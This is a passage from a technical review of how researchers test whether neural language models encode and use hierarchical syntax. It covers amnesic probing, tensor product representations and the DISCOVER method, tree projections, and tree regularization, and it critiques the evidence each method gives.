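Phrase boundaries are the edges of constituents, so they matter most for hierarchical computation. Probes identified them far more accurately than guessing, which is right about 59% of the time. Removing this information didn't harm BERT's predictions at all, so BERT seems to encode it but not use it.

However, BERT's input included the words it was predicting, so predicting them required little grammar. When Elazar and colleagues masked each word, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random information lowered it to 57.3%. The effect was larger when they removed information about phrase boundaries from the middle layers. BERT may use constituents in those layers and no longer use them by the last layer.

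Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT needs information about dependency links, but their experiment can't show whether BERT uses it. Removing this information meant deleting almost the whole hidden state, and random deletion did nearly as much damage. When the words were masked, both kinds of removal left accuracy at 4.67%.

*LEACE* (2023) repeated the experiment for parts of speech with a method that removes linear information more precisely and deletes less, because the original method removed so many directions that its effects were hard to attribute to one property. Removing part-of-speech information did the most harm at layer 11, although probes read it best from earlier layers. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) continues this work. None of these methods can rule out that the information remains in a nonlinear form. Probe scores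 have also failed to predict how well models do on grammar tests.

### How trees form across layers

Most probing studies look at one layer at a time, which says little about the order in which a model builds a tree. *Derivational Probing* (2025) applies the structural probe to successive layers of BERT and compares links inside small phrases, such as a subject or an object, with links between the main verb and its direct dependents. If S(ℓ) is the percentage of correct links using layers up to ℓ, then the expected layer is

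E = Σ ℓ × (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ − 1)) / Σ (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ − 1))

The expected layer is the average layer at which a probe's score improves, weighted by the size of each improvement. If the score rises by 20 points at layer 1 and by another 20 at layer 5, the expected layer is 3.

In both sizes of BERT and all four sentence types, the expected layer was lower for small phrases than for the main verb's links. A computation that combines small units into larger ones should produce this order. But links inside small phrases also tend to be shorter, and the structural probe is better at finding short links. So the same pattern could arise if a model made information about distant words available only in later layers, without composing anything.

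*Derivational Probing* also reports that the layer at which the main verb's links form is related to success on agreement, even when the final tree is correct. BERT-base got 984 of 1,000 agreement pairs right, which leaves only 16 failures to compare with the successes. The study didn't change when the links form, so it can't show that their timing caused the failures.

*StructLens* (Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues, 2026) links each token (a word or part of a word) to the earlier token with the most similar hidden state, which requires neither a trained probe nor gold trees. It then measures how often groups of linked tokens are contiguous, meaning that they sit next to each other in the text. Contiguous groups were most common in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and shuffling the text made them less common. Across training checkpoints of OLMo 2, small groups appeared earlier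 than larger ones.

Hewitt and Liang's objection that a probe could have learned the task itself doesn't apply here, because there is no trained probe. But the groups are only spans, so "John loves" would count as much as "loves Mary". The results therefore show local organisation that may or may not follow syntax.

### What a successful probe establishes

*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* acknowledges that probing can settle only a "proxy question", which is whether a model encodes something in a form that the probe can extract. With good baselines, the structural probe provides fairly convincing evidence that ELMo and BERT encode syntax in such a form. Training on text alone gave their hidden states a geometry that matches much of a dependency tree, and neither word order nor an untrained network can explain the match.

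A successful structural probe doesn't show that a model composes meanings along the tree, even if the model uses the tree. The compositional equation requires a value for "loves Mary" as a unit, but the structural probe compares only the vectors of single words. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) looks for constituents instead, but finding where a constituent begins and ends wouldn't show how the model computes the constituent's value. Murty and colleagues' measure tests these values and doesn't need gold trees.

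A failed probe doesn't rule out composition either. A tree-structured network is compositional by design, but it represents larger units in separate vectors further up the tree, and its word vectors are the same in every sentence. A structural probe would therefore find no more syntax in those word vectors than in ELMo's word vectors without context.

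## Replacing a network's representations with symbolic ones

Unlike a probe, which extracts one property from a hidden state, another group of intrinsic measures approximates the whole state. Researchers build a second model that is compositional by design, fit its vectors as closely as possible to the network's, and measure the remaining gap. They can then replace the network's vectors with the second model's and test whether the network still works.

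### Tree reconstruction error

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, turned the compositional equation, m(s) = φ(m(l), m(r)), into a score. The researcher supplies a tree for every input, a composition function φ and a measure δ of the distance between two representations. The vectors of the smallest parts, such as words, are unknown. If ηₚ stands for the vector of part p, the compositional model is

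m̂(p) = ηₚ for a smallest part p

m̂(s) = φ(m̂(l), m̂(r)) for anything larger

An optimisation procedure looks for the vectors ηₚ that bring m̂(x) as close as possible to the network's own representation f(x), over all n inputs. The tree reconstruction error is the average distance left over:

error = (1/n) Σ δ(f(xᵢ), m̂(xᵢ))

Suppose a network represents coloured shapes by single numbers: 3 for a red circle, 5 for a red square, 4 for a blue circle and 6 for a blue square. If φ is addition, the values red = 1, blue = 2, circle = 2 and square = 4 reproduce all four numbers, so the error is zero. If the blue square were 8 instead, the best choice of values would still leave an average error of 0.5.

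The score depends heavily on which functions are allowed for φ. Andreas proves that if every input has its own tree and φ can be any function, some φ brings the error to zero. That φ could be a table listing the right output for each pair of parts, much like Block's table of conversations. A low error is therefore informative only if φ is simple.

As a check, Andreas computed the error for the vectors of two-word phrases, using addition as φ, and compared it with people's ratings of how far each phrase's meaning follows from its words. Phrases with higher errors tended to get lower ratings, but the correlation was modest (−0.34). The errors were among the lowest for "application form" and "polo shirt" and among the highest for "lip service" and "nest egg".

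Andreas also trained 100 pairs of networks in which a speaker described objects to a listener in an invented code. Codes with a lower error lost less accuracy on new combinations of objects (r = 0.50), but they also tended to communicate worse overall (r = 0.57). Some speakers sent the same message whatever they saw, which satisfies the compositional equation but tells the listener nothing about the objects. A low error wasn't necessary for generalization. Two codes with errors of 4.30 and 2.96 scored 0.61 and 0.59 on new combinations.

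*Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) adapts the score to phrases in language models. The adapted score takes the vectors of a phrase's two parts from the model, so only φ is learned. It still needs annotated trees to determine where to divide the phrase, whereas Murty and colleagues' tree projections need none.

### Tensor product representations

Addition is a poor choice of φ for most sentences because it ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same vector. In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed a solution called the tensor product representation, which treats a structure as a set of elements, or fillers, each paired with a position, or role. In "cats chase dogs", the filler "cats" has the role of subject. Every filler has a vector f and every role has a vector r. Their tensor product, f ⊗ r, is a grid of each number in f multiplied by each number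 in r. The sum of the grids for all the pairs represents the whole structure.

For a two-letter list, let the letters be A = (1, 2) and B = (3, 1), and the roles be first = (1, 0) and second = (1, 1). The table gives each grid row by row.

| | List AB | List BA |
|---|---|---|
| Letter vectors simply added | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| First letter ⊗ first | (1, 0), (2, 0) | (3, 0), (1, 0) |
| Second letter ⊗ second | (3, 3), (1, 1) | (1, 1), (2, 2) |
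| Sum of the two grids | (4, 3), (3, 1) | (4, 1), (3, 2) |

AB and BA have the same simple sum but different grids, so the grids preserve the order. Subtracting the second number in each row from the first recovers the item in first position. This gives (1, 2), the vector for A, from AB's grid and (3, 1), the vector for B, from BA's. The subtraction works because it turns the role vector for "first" into 1 and the one for "second" into 0. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, show that a linear probe performs the same kind of operation. They built probes directly from fitted tensor products, and these did about as well as probes trained in the usual way.

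A hidden state is a single row of numbers, often of a different length from the grid. Researchers therefore flatten the grid and apply a linear map, which gives

h ≈ W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Training adjusts W, b and the vectors for fillers and roles until the right side is as close as possible to the network's hidden state h. The linear map accounts for superficial differences, such as the same numbers appearing in a different order. The researcher must decide beforehand which fillers and roles each input contains.

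### The substitution test

In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) fitted this formula to GRUs that processed lists of up to six digits. The encoder passes each list to the decoder as a single vector. They then removed the encoder and ran the decoder on the formula's vectors without further training. Substitution accuracy is the percentage of lists for which the decoder still gives the right output. Unlike the distance between the formula's vectors and the encoder's, it counts only differences that affect the decoder's output.

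They compared several sets of roles. A digit's role could be its position counted from the left, from the right or from both ends ("two-sided"), or its position in a tree drawn over the list. In the unordered version, all digits had the same role, so the formula recorded which digits were present but not where. The table shows average substitution accuracy in per cent for networks that read and wrote from left to right.

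| Task | From left | From right | Two-sided | Tree | Unordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the list | 87 | 11 | 99 | 25 | 0 |
| Reverse it | 6 | 99 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Alternate between its two ends | 27 | 18 | 99 | 36 | 0 |
| Sort it | 90 | 90 | 92 | 89 | 89 |

The networks evidently encoded positions in whatever way suited the task. For sorting, which doesn't depend on the original order, the unordered version did almost as well as any other. For networks with a tree-structured encoder and decoder, only tree positions gave a good approximation. No set of roles worked for networks that processed the list in both directions, so the formula is too restrictive to fit every network. Those networks had copied only 83% of lists correctly even with their original representations.

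Results for four existing sentence encoders were much weaker. On most tasks, a classifier kept its original predictions about as often with representations built from unordered words as with those built from words and their roles. The clearest exceptions were in judging whether one sentence follows from another. For SPINN, a tree-structured network, agreement on that task was 76% with tree positions as roles and 58% with unordered words. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the encoders' training tasks may not have required much sentence structure.

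### Seven large language models

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) extended the method, now called DISCOVER, to transformers and large language models in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They started with ten GRUs that reversed lists of letters without error. With two-sided positions, substitution accuracy was at least 99.98% in all ten, while unordered letters gave poor results. They then tested four network designs on three tasks, and two-sided positions averaged over 99% in every combination except one, which averaged 97.3%. Roles defined by a letter's two neighbours always did worse, although there were 729 of them and only 21 two-sided positions, so a larger number of roles doesn't explain the success of two-sided positions.

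Language models have no single vector for a whole sentence, so McCoy and colleagues used the vector for the full stop, the first position that can draw on every word. They trained a separate transformer to reconstruct the sentence from this vector, then replaced the vector with DISCOVER's approximation of it. They tested seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. For every model, the transformer perfectly reconstructed sentences like "The spy helped the poet" from approximations that used the roles subject, verb and object.

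That result provides little evidence about syntax, because the subject of such a sentence is always its second word. On sentences with more varied structures, two-sided positions worked much better than roles taken from dependency trees, even when the separate transformer had to produce a parse tree instead of the sentence. The full stop's vector therefore seems to record mainly word order.

The separate transformer often did better with the approximation than with the vectors it had trained on. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it reconstructed 96% of the varied sentences from the approximation and 71% from the model's own vectors. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the language model implements a symbolic structure imperfectly and that DISCOVER removes the imperfections. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because DISCOVER receives every word and its correct position as input, so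 it can restore details that the model's own vector has lost.

These experiments do not show whether a language model uses the structure itself. To test this, the researchers gave GPT-OSS six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense, or as questions. They replaced the model's vectors for the variable part of each prompt at every layer and had it write its answer from the replacements. The most successful roles combined an earlier word's place in the problem with the current word's place. For example, the vector for an adjective in the object would contain the subject noun in a role specific to that pair of places. With these roles, average accuracy was within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own on every task.

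On the three language tasks, however, two-sided positions did nearly as well as these syntactic roles, so the substitution test alone is weak evidence that GPT-OSS relies on the roles.

### Moving a word to another role

Stronger evidence comes from changing one part of a representation. Since the formula is a sum, moving a word to another role should only require subtracting one pair and adding another. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the edit that moves "polite" to the subject is

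h′ = h − W(f_polite ⊗ r_object adjective) + W(f_polite ⊗ r_subject adjective)

If the network's vectors have this structure, the network should respond as though it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) had already used this kind of edit on a recurrent network trained on SCAN, and the network's output changed as predicted. The new vector here comes from the formula, whereas other interventions usually take it from the network's response to other inputs.

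In GPT-OSS, each word's vector also carries information about earlier words, so McCoy and colleagues applied a version of the edit to every vector that should contain the pair. On the present-tense task, the edits succeeded for 98% of adjectives, 89% of prepositional phrases and 96% of relative clauses. Relative clauses are a demanding case because moving them also required a verb to change from singular to plural. Across 31 kinds of edit on the six tasks, the average success rate was 90.3%. Editing only a word's own vector was usually enough to replace the word with another, but worked much less well for moving it. Information about structure therefore seems to be spread over more of the input than information about individual words.

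Such an edit might still change only a word's position in the sequence. The researchers tested this with pairs of sentences like these:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In each sentence, the edit moves "popular" from the fifth word to the eighth, just before "librarian". In the first, the adjective moves from a phrase inside the subject to the object. In the second, it moves from the object's main noun to a phrase that modifies the object. If only word order mattered, the edit designed for one sentence should also work on the other.

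Edits succeeded 94–100% of the time on the sentences they were designed for. When the researchers swapped the edits, those involving prepositional phrases succeeded at most 7% of the time, which is good evidence that GPT-OSS distinguishes positions in a tree. The evidence from relative clauses is less clear, because those swapped edits succeeded up to 61% of the time.

### Pairings left out of the fit

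A network could pass the substitution test without using the same vector for "John" in every role. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of a system without shared parts, John-agent and John-patient are separate units. The formula can imitate such a system by learning, in effect, a separate vector for each pair of word and role. McCoy and colleagues demonstrated this with an encoder that gave every pair of letter and position its own random vector, which DISCOVER approximated well despite the lack of shared parts.

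To detect shared parts, they fitted the formula without some pairings, such as the letter C in third position, and then tested it on lists that contained them. The network itself had trained on these pairings. If the network had no shared parts, the formula could place the letters in familiar pairings correctly but could only order the others by chance. There are n! ways to order n letters, so its accuracy would be at most 1/n!, or about 17% for three unseen pairings.

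DISCOVER failed completely on the encoder with random vectors, as it should. It did well above the 1/n! limit on nearly all the small networks, on the middle layers of all seven language models, and on GPT-OSS for five of the six tasks (all but arithmetic). In many cases, this required a penalty on unneeded dimensions in the formula. In three language models, accuracy on examples with five unseen pairings was 0% without the penalty and 86–90% with it. Without the penalty, the formula can treat each pairing separately even if the network doesn't, so the 0% scores aren't evidence against shared parts in the network.

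These results don't show that the networks themselves could handle new pairings. A network may develop well-organised vectors only for the pairings in its training data. McCoy and colleagues suggest this may be why networks can have compositional representations and still fail tests like COGS.

### What a good approximation leaves open

DISCOVER can only test roles that a researcher has thought of. Identifying the roles is manageable for lists, template sentences and board games. For example, *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses squares as roles and colours as fillers to decode the board inside OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on Othello. Identifying the roles in ordinary text is much harder. If the approximation is poor, the network may not have a role-filler structure, or the researcher may have proposed the wrong roles. Soulos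 and colleagues reduced this problem by learning the roles from the network's vectors.

A good approximation doesn't identify the roles uniquely, because a richer set of roles can fit a simpler network. For example, two-sided positions could perfectly approximate a network that counted only from the left, if the formula gave the same vector to all roles with the same position from the left. One could find the simplest sufficient set by removing distinctions between roles until accuracy fell. McCoy and colleagues didn't do this, because they wanted to know whether any tensor product representation would fit. Their best scheme for the Python task had 3,771 roles, so the network may well use a simpler one.

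The method also describes representations, not the process that produces them, and McCoy and colleagues don't claim that networks compute tensor products. This is a serious gap for studying hierarchical computation. In 7 + −6 × 3, the fillers are the digits and symbols, so none of them is −18, the value of the constituent −6 × 3. A successful substitution shows how GPT-OSS encodes the problem, but not whether it computes the product before the sum. Similarly, a role such as "adjective in the object" records a word's place in a tree, but the network might never form a vector for the whole phrase.

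An approximation can preserve a network's behaviour without matching its vectors closely. For small recurrent networks, Zhang and McCoy got a substitution accuracy of 99.97% from an approximation that explained 94% of the variation in the vectors. For language models reading sentences of one fixed type, they report only that the approximation explained more than 60% of the variation. The unexplained variation may be noise, or it may affect the network's behaviour on inputs that the test didn't include.

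### Simplified models on new data

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* that the second possibility occurs with other kinds of simplification. They trained small transformers to predict the type of the next closing bracket in sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The transformers were perfect on sequences with familiar arrangements of opening and closing brackets, nearly perfect on new arrangements and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

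Friedman and colleagues simplified the vectors that attention compares in one layer. One version kept only the directions in which the vectors varied most. With four of these directions, the simplified model made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar arrangements, but its predictions differed considerably on new ones, which the original still handled almost perfectly. Anyone who had studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalised.

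Another version made the layer attend only to the best match. It agreed with the original except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better and so would have led to an overestimate of the original's performance. Friedman and colleagues also trained transformers on Java code and found that simplified versions of them became less faithful on other programming languages.

One reason is that the directions with the most variation aren't always the ones that matter for a given input. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives an example in a network trained to recognise an easy feature and a hard one. With only the top two directions kept, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard one.

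DISCOVER's success on pairings left out of the fit partly addresses this concern, but its two-sided positions can't be tested on longer lists in the same way. If the formula is fitted to lists of up to six letters, each letter's distances from the two ends add up to at most five, whereas in a seven-letter list they always add up to six. Every letter in the longer list therefore has a role with no fitted vector, so the formula can't be used to predict how the network would behave on a test like SCAN's length split.

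## Measuring how tree-like a transformer is without a given grammar

Tree reconstruction error and DISCOVER can only test structures that a researcher proposes in advance, and for some kinds of data nobody knows the right trees. Murty and colleagues instead search all possible trees for the one that best fits a transformer's vectors, which they call its tree projection. Their method doesn't require training a second network.

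Since a constituent's value shouldn't depend on its surroundings, the method measures how much each span's vector changes when the transformer has no access to the rest of the sentence.

### From spans to a tree score

Take the span "red apples" in "red apples are delicious". The transformer first processes the sentence normally, and the final-layer vectors of "red" and "apples" add up to the span's vector in context, v. The transformer then processes the sentence again with a mask on its attention, so that the two words can draw on each other but not on "are" or "delicious". Their new vectors add up to a context-free vector, ṽ. The distance between the two is

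SCI = 1 − (v · ṽ) / (‖v‖ ‖ṽ‖)

This is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and grows as their directions diverge. SCI stands for span contextual invariance, a confusing name because a lower value means the span is more invariant.

The tree projection is the tree whose spans have the smallest total distance. Take the sentence "red apples are delicious", with invented distances of 0.05 for "red apples", 0.40 for "apples are", 0.10 for "are delicious", 0.35 for "red apples are" and 0.30 for "apples are delicious". A four-word sentence has five possible binary trees. The table leaves out the single words and the whole sentence because they appear in all five trees and can't affect the comparison.

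| Tree | Distances | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| [red apples] [are delicious] | 0.05 + 0.10 | 0.15 |
| [[red apples] are] delicious | 0.05 + 0.35 | 0.40 |
| [red [apples are]] delicious | 0.40 + 0.35 | 0.75 |
| red [[apples are] delicious] | 0.40 + 0.30 | 0.70 |
| red [apples [are delicious]] | 0.10 + 0.30 | 0.40 |

The projection is the tree in the first row, which is also the one a linguist would draw. The tree score is the average cost of all the trees minus the lowest cost, here 0.48 − 0.15 = 0.33. A dataset's tree score is the average over all its sentences.

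The subtraction accounts for encoders that ignore context altogether. In such an encoder every distance is 0, so every tree fits perfectly. The encoder's tree score is also 0, which is reasonable because no tree describes it better than any other.

Because of the subtraction, however, the score doesn't measure only how well a tree fits. If all the distances in the example doubled, the best tree would fit less well, with a distance of 0.30, but the score would rise to 0.66. A network's score can therefore rise either because its constituents depend less on context or because other spans depend more on it.

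Checking every tree soon becomes impractical, since a ten-word sentence has 4,862 possible trees. Murty and colleagues instead split the sentence at the point where the two parts have the lowest total distance, then split each part in the same way. In the example, splitting after "apples" gives a total distance of 0.15, while the other two splits give 0.30 and 0.35. This procedure is fast but can miss the best tree.

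Their program also estimates the average cost with little computation, by trying one random split at each branching point of the tree it has found. The resulting scores don't quite match the definition. On the example, the program would give about 0.12 on average instead of 0.33. Its scores are still useful for comparing versions of a model on the same sentences.

If gold trees are available, one can also check how well the projection matches them. The bracketing score, or F1, combines the share of the projection's spans that are in the gold tree with the share of the gold tree's spans that are in the projection. A network could have a high tree score and a low bracketing score if it consistently combined words according to trees that differ from the gold trees.

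### What the theorem guarantees

Murty and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that, with the best choice of trees and weights, a tree-structured network approximates the transformer's span vectors with a total error no greater than the sum of these distances over the tree projections. In the example, some tree-structured network would reproduce the transformer's vectors for the two-word constituents with a total error of at most 0.15.

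The proof uses a tree-structured network that outputs the context-free vector ṽ for every span. By definition, its distance from the transformer on each span is that span's SCI, so its total error is the sum of the SCIs. The best tree-structured network must have an error no larger than this.

Some other vector might have a smaller total distance than ṽ to a span's vectors across all the sentences that contain the span, in which case the projection might not be the best tree. Murty and colleagues assume that no such vector exists. With the distance used here, this means ṽ must point in the same direction as the average of the span's vectors after each is scaled to length 1. They checked this on randomly chosen spans and found that it held approximately late in training on two of their three datasets.

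The imagined network in the proof can store any vector for any span, so SCI has the same weakness as tree reconstruction error with an unrestricted φ. A transformer could give "red apples" and "green apples" two unrelated vectors that stay the same in every sentence. Both phrases would then have a distance of 0, even though the transformer had no general rule for combining a colour with a noun. SCI tests whether a constituent's vector is independent of its context, not whether a simple φ produces that vector from the parts, which would let a network handle new phrases.

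*Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* tests directly for a simple φ, using 823,000 phrases from the Penn Treebank and four models, including BERT and GPT-2. An affine function, which adds weighted copies of the two parts' vectors and a constant, predicted the phrase's vector with some accuracy, in most cases better than plain addition or a small neural network. These models' vectors all point in roughly the same direction, which inflates raw cosine similarities, so the study also compared each prediction with the vector of a random phrase.

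In the same study, people rated how far the meanings of idioms and matched ordinary phrases follow from their parts. For example, the idiom "sail under false colors" was paired with "distribute among poor parishioners". The affine function approximated many of the models' phrase vectors, but how well it fitted them largely failed to match people's ratings.

### Eight encoders on three datasets

Murty and colleagues trained transformers with encoders of two, four or six layers on COGS, GeoQuery and M-PCFGSET. GeoQuery pairs questions about US geography, such as "What is the population density of Wyoming?", with logical forms. M-PCFGSET is a modified version of PCFG SET without the commas between a function's two inputs, so a network must infer where the first input ends. It also replaces functions that discard one of two lists with functions that interleave the two, for example turning AB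 and CD into ACBD. This change makes it more like natural language, where the meaning of a sentence rarely leaves out the meaning of a constituent.

The six-layer transformer overfitted GeoQuery, which has only 434 training examples, compared with 24,115 for COGS and 65,734 for M-PCFGSET. This left eight encoders in total. All the decoders had two layers, so that most of the processing would happen in the encoder, which Murty and colleagues measured.

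The tree score rose during training in every encoder except the four-layer one on GeoQuery, so in seven of the eight. On COGS and M-PCFGSET, the projections of all the encoders also moved closer to the gold trees. The table compares the bracketing scores at the best checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training) with those of trees built without a network. In a right-branching tree, each word combines with everything after it.

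| Source of the tree | COGS | M-PCFGSET | GeoQuery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree projection | 75.6 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| Always right-branching | 75.2 | 58.1 | 69.7 |
| Always left-branching | 30.2 | 17.9 | 26.0 |
| Random | 44.9 | 26.8 | 41.0 |

The projections match the gold trees better than chance, but they do as well as always branching to the right only on COGS, where the scores differ by 0.4 points. The results therefore support the claim that the encoders became more tree-like much more strongly than the claim that they learned the right trees. They also fit poorly with the paper's abstract, which reports that the method sometimes recovers the same trees as supervised parsers.

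Gold trees also helped to produce these scores. Murty and colleagues left attention unrestricted up to a threshold layer and applied the mask only after that layer. For each transformer, they chose the threshold that gave the best bracketing score against the gold trees, because this often improved the induced trees considerably. A researcher without gold trees would have to choose the threshold some other way.

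The threshold also weakens the theorem. If it is above zero, words in the span take in some context before the mask begins, so "red apples" may have a different "context-free" vector in each sentence. The proof requires a single vector per span for its hypothetical network to store, so it doesn't strictly cover nonzero thresholds.

### Comparison with a probe

For comparison, Murty and colleagues trained a probe, a one-layer transformer decoder, to write out the gold tree from the encoder's final vectors. The probe did about equally well on every checkpoint of the four-layer encoder after the first 4,000 training steps on COGS and after the first 50,000 on M-PCFGSET. The projections' bracketing scores kept rising for much longer, and on M-PCFGSET the projections were better than the probe's trees, even though only the probe was trained on gold trees.

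They conclude that probing is less effective at discovering hidden tree structure. Another explanation is that the two methods measure different things. Early in training, an encoder might already hold enough information to reconstruct the tree, but only later make the tree's constituents independent of their surroundings. In that case both curves would be accurate. The later change is closer to what the compositional equation requires, so the projections would still be the more informative measure of hierarchical computation.

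### Noise inside and outside a constituent

If the projections describe how an encoder works, a word's vector should depend more on words in its own constituent than on words outside it. In "[red apples] [are delicious]", both "red" and "are" are next to "apples", but only "red" is in the same constituent. Murty and colleagues added a little random noise to the input vector of one neighbour or the other and measured how far the vector for "apples" moved. They used 500 inputs from each dataset and always compared words at equal distances, so a preference for nearby words could not produce the effect.

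In six of the eight encoders, noise inside the constituent had a significantly larger effect than noise outside it. With constituents from random trees, the two effects were similar. This shows that the trees aren't an artefact of masking attention, which the networks never encountered in training. But it isn't independent evidence of composition, since both the noise and the mask test how much a word depends on its context.

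### Tree scores and generalization

Murty and colleagues also tested whether more tree-like encoders generalize better to new combinations. They trained the four-layer model five times each on COGS and GeoQuery, and at checkpoints throughout training they measured the tree score, the bracketing score, in-domain accuracy and accuracy on held-out combinations. On both datasets, both scores correlated more strongly with held-out accuracy than in-domain accuracy did. They left out M-PCFGSET because in-domain accuracy predicted generalization perfectly there.

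When several checkpoints have similar in-domain accuracy and no test of new combinations is available, Murty and colleagues suggest choosing the one with the highest tree score. Their evidence supports this for checkpoints of one small model on two tasks, so there is only limited evidence that it would work for other models.

The correlation is weaker evidence that tree-like computation causes generalization. Many things change as a network trains, and any two quantities that both rise will correlate, as Murty and colleagues point out for COGS. Successive checkpoints of one run also resemble each other, so hundreds of checkpoints from five runs provide much less evidence than hundreds of separately trained networks would. In-domain accuracy is also an easy predictor to beat, because it barely varies once transformers reach nearly 100% on COGS.

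The GeoQuery result is harder to attribute to a shared upward trend, because only the four-layer encoder's tree score hadn't risen steadily in the earlier experiment. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tracked tree scores through much longer training in a follow-up paper, *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*.

### Training on masked words

All these encoders learned from correct outputs such as logical forms, which are themselves hierarchical. To see whether sentences alone would be enough, Murty and colleagues trained five encoders on COGS and GeoQuery to fill in masked words, as BERT does. The projections didn't move closer to the gold trees in any of them, and the tree score rose in only two or three (the paper gives both counts). Murty and colleagues conclude that this kind of training may not produce tree-like computation when data are scarce.

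Models trained on far more text give a different result. Li and Lu (2023), in *Contextual Distortion Reveals Constituency*, extracted trees from BERT and RoBERTa with a closely related method. For every span in a sentence, they altered the sentence in ways modelled on linguists' tests for constituents and measured how much the model's vectors changed. For "a film" in "They watched a film this afternoon", they separately replaced the phrase with a single masked word, masked everything around it, and moved it to the start and end of the sentence. They chose the tree whose spans had the smallest total change in the vectors.

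On the Penn Treebank, the four models Li and Lu tested scored between 46.7 and 49.0, while a baseline that always branches to the right scored 39.8. Murty and colleagues' negative result therefore seems to reflect their small datasets rather than a general limit of learning from masked words. Li and Lu used gold trees to choose which layer to examine but made no other adjustments to fit the trees.

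Their results also suggest that independence from context identifies some constituents better than others. With BERT-base, the method found 65% of noun phrases and 74% of prepositional phrases, compared with 25% and 42% for trees that always branch to the right. But the method found only 39% of verb phrases, compared with 72% for right-branching trees. Li and Lu suggest that it works well on noun and prepositional phrases because their meaning usually doesn't depend on the context. A verb phrase such as "loves Mary" lacks a subject, so its vector may well change with the subject even in a model that treats the phrase as a unit.

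Longer spans generally moved less, whether or not they were constituents, because they leave fewer words outside them to disturb. Li and Lu therefore rescaled each span's movement relative to spans of the same length in the sentence. Murty and colleagues' formula does not correct for length. If their distances have the same bias, their projections will tend to favour trees with long constituents, and a tree that always branches to the right has the longest constituents possible.

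### Training a transformer to follow trees

A correlation between tree-like computation and generalization doesn't show which causes the other, or whether something else causes both. One way to find out is to make a transformer more tree-like and see whether it generalizes better. Nandi, Manning and Murty (2025), in *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization*, did this by adding a second term to the training loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. This doesn't change the transformer's design, and the trained model doesn't need trees when it is used.

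SCI itself would be slow to compute during training, because each span needs another pass through the network. Tree regularization uses a cheaper measure of independence. In a language model that reads from left to right, the hidden state hⱼ at word j can summarise everything up to that word. For the span from word i to word j, the measure is

SCIN(i, j) = ‖orth(hⱼ, hᵢ₋₁)‖ + ‖orth(hⱼ₊₁, hⱼ)‖

where orth(x, y) = x − (x · y)y is what remains of x after removing the part that points along y. The value is high if the state at the end of the span has little in common with the state just before the span, and the state just after the span has little in common with the one at its end.

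The loss uses trees from an existing parser or an annotated dataset. For each constituent, it considers every point where the constituent could divide in two and adds up the SCIN values of the two parts. If s(q) is this sum for a division after word q, and the correct division is after word p, the loss is

log Σ exp(s(q)) − s(p)

where the sum covers all possible values of q. Suppose a four-word sentence divides in the middle. If all three possible divisions had a sum of 1, the loss would be log 3, or about 1.10. If the sum for the correct division rose to 2, the loss would fall to about 0.55. Training thus increases the independence of the correct parts relative to the alternatives.

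Nandi and colleagues applied this loss at a single layer, usually to about a quarter of its attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer). The table gives accuracy as a percentage. The first two rows cover McCoy and colleagues' tasks with two possible rules. SyntaxGym is a set of grammar tests that compare the surprisal of particular words.

| Model | Test | Standard training | With tree regularization |
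|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | Questions | 42.1 | 99.6 |
| 4 layers | Tense | 47.2 | 90.4 |
| 16 layers, newspaper text | BLiMP | 72.2 | 74.8 |
| 16 layers, newspaper text | SyntaxGym | 71.9 | 80.0 |
| Sheared Llama 1.3B, further training | BLiMP | 80.7 | 81.9 |
| Sheared Llama 1.3B, further training | SyntaxGym | 83.9 | 85.5 |

The most striking results are on questions and tense, where an ordinary transformer followed the hierarchical rule after training on correct trees. Among McCoy and colleagues' recurrent networks, only one with correct trees built into its structure did so on both tasks. On questions, the tree-trained transformer also reached its final accuracy about ten times sooner than the standard transformers did. These results are averages of only four runs each, on a small artificial vocabulary.

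The benefits were smaller for Sheared Llama, a language model that had already been trained on a lot of text. Most of its improvement came from further training on newspaper text, which by itself raised its BLiMP score from 73.6% to 80.7%. Nandi and colleagues suspect that what a model learns in its original training is hard to change.

To check whether correct trees matter, Nandi and colleagues repeated the 16-layer experiment with random ones. The SyntaxGym score was 71.8%, almost the same as with standard training, so the whole gain on that test depended on correct trees. On BLiMP, random trees still gave nearly half the improvement that correct trees did, raising the score to 73.4%. Some of the benefit on BLiMP may therefore come from any extra constraint on the hidden states, even one based on wrong trees. Nandi and colleagues think the results differ because BLiMP makes a coarser comparison,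 between the probabilities of whole sentences.

The exact form of the constraint also matters. When independence was measured by cosine similarity instead, the model scored 70.6% on BLiMP, lower than with standard training, and 76.4% on SyntaxGym. Such similar measures should have had more similar effects if separating constituents from their context were all that mattered.

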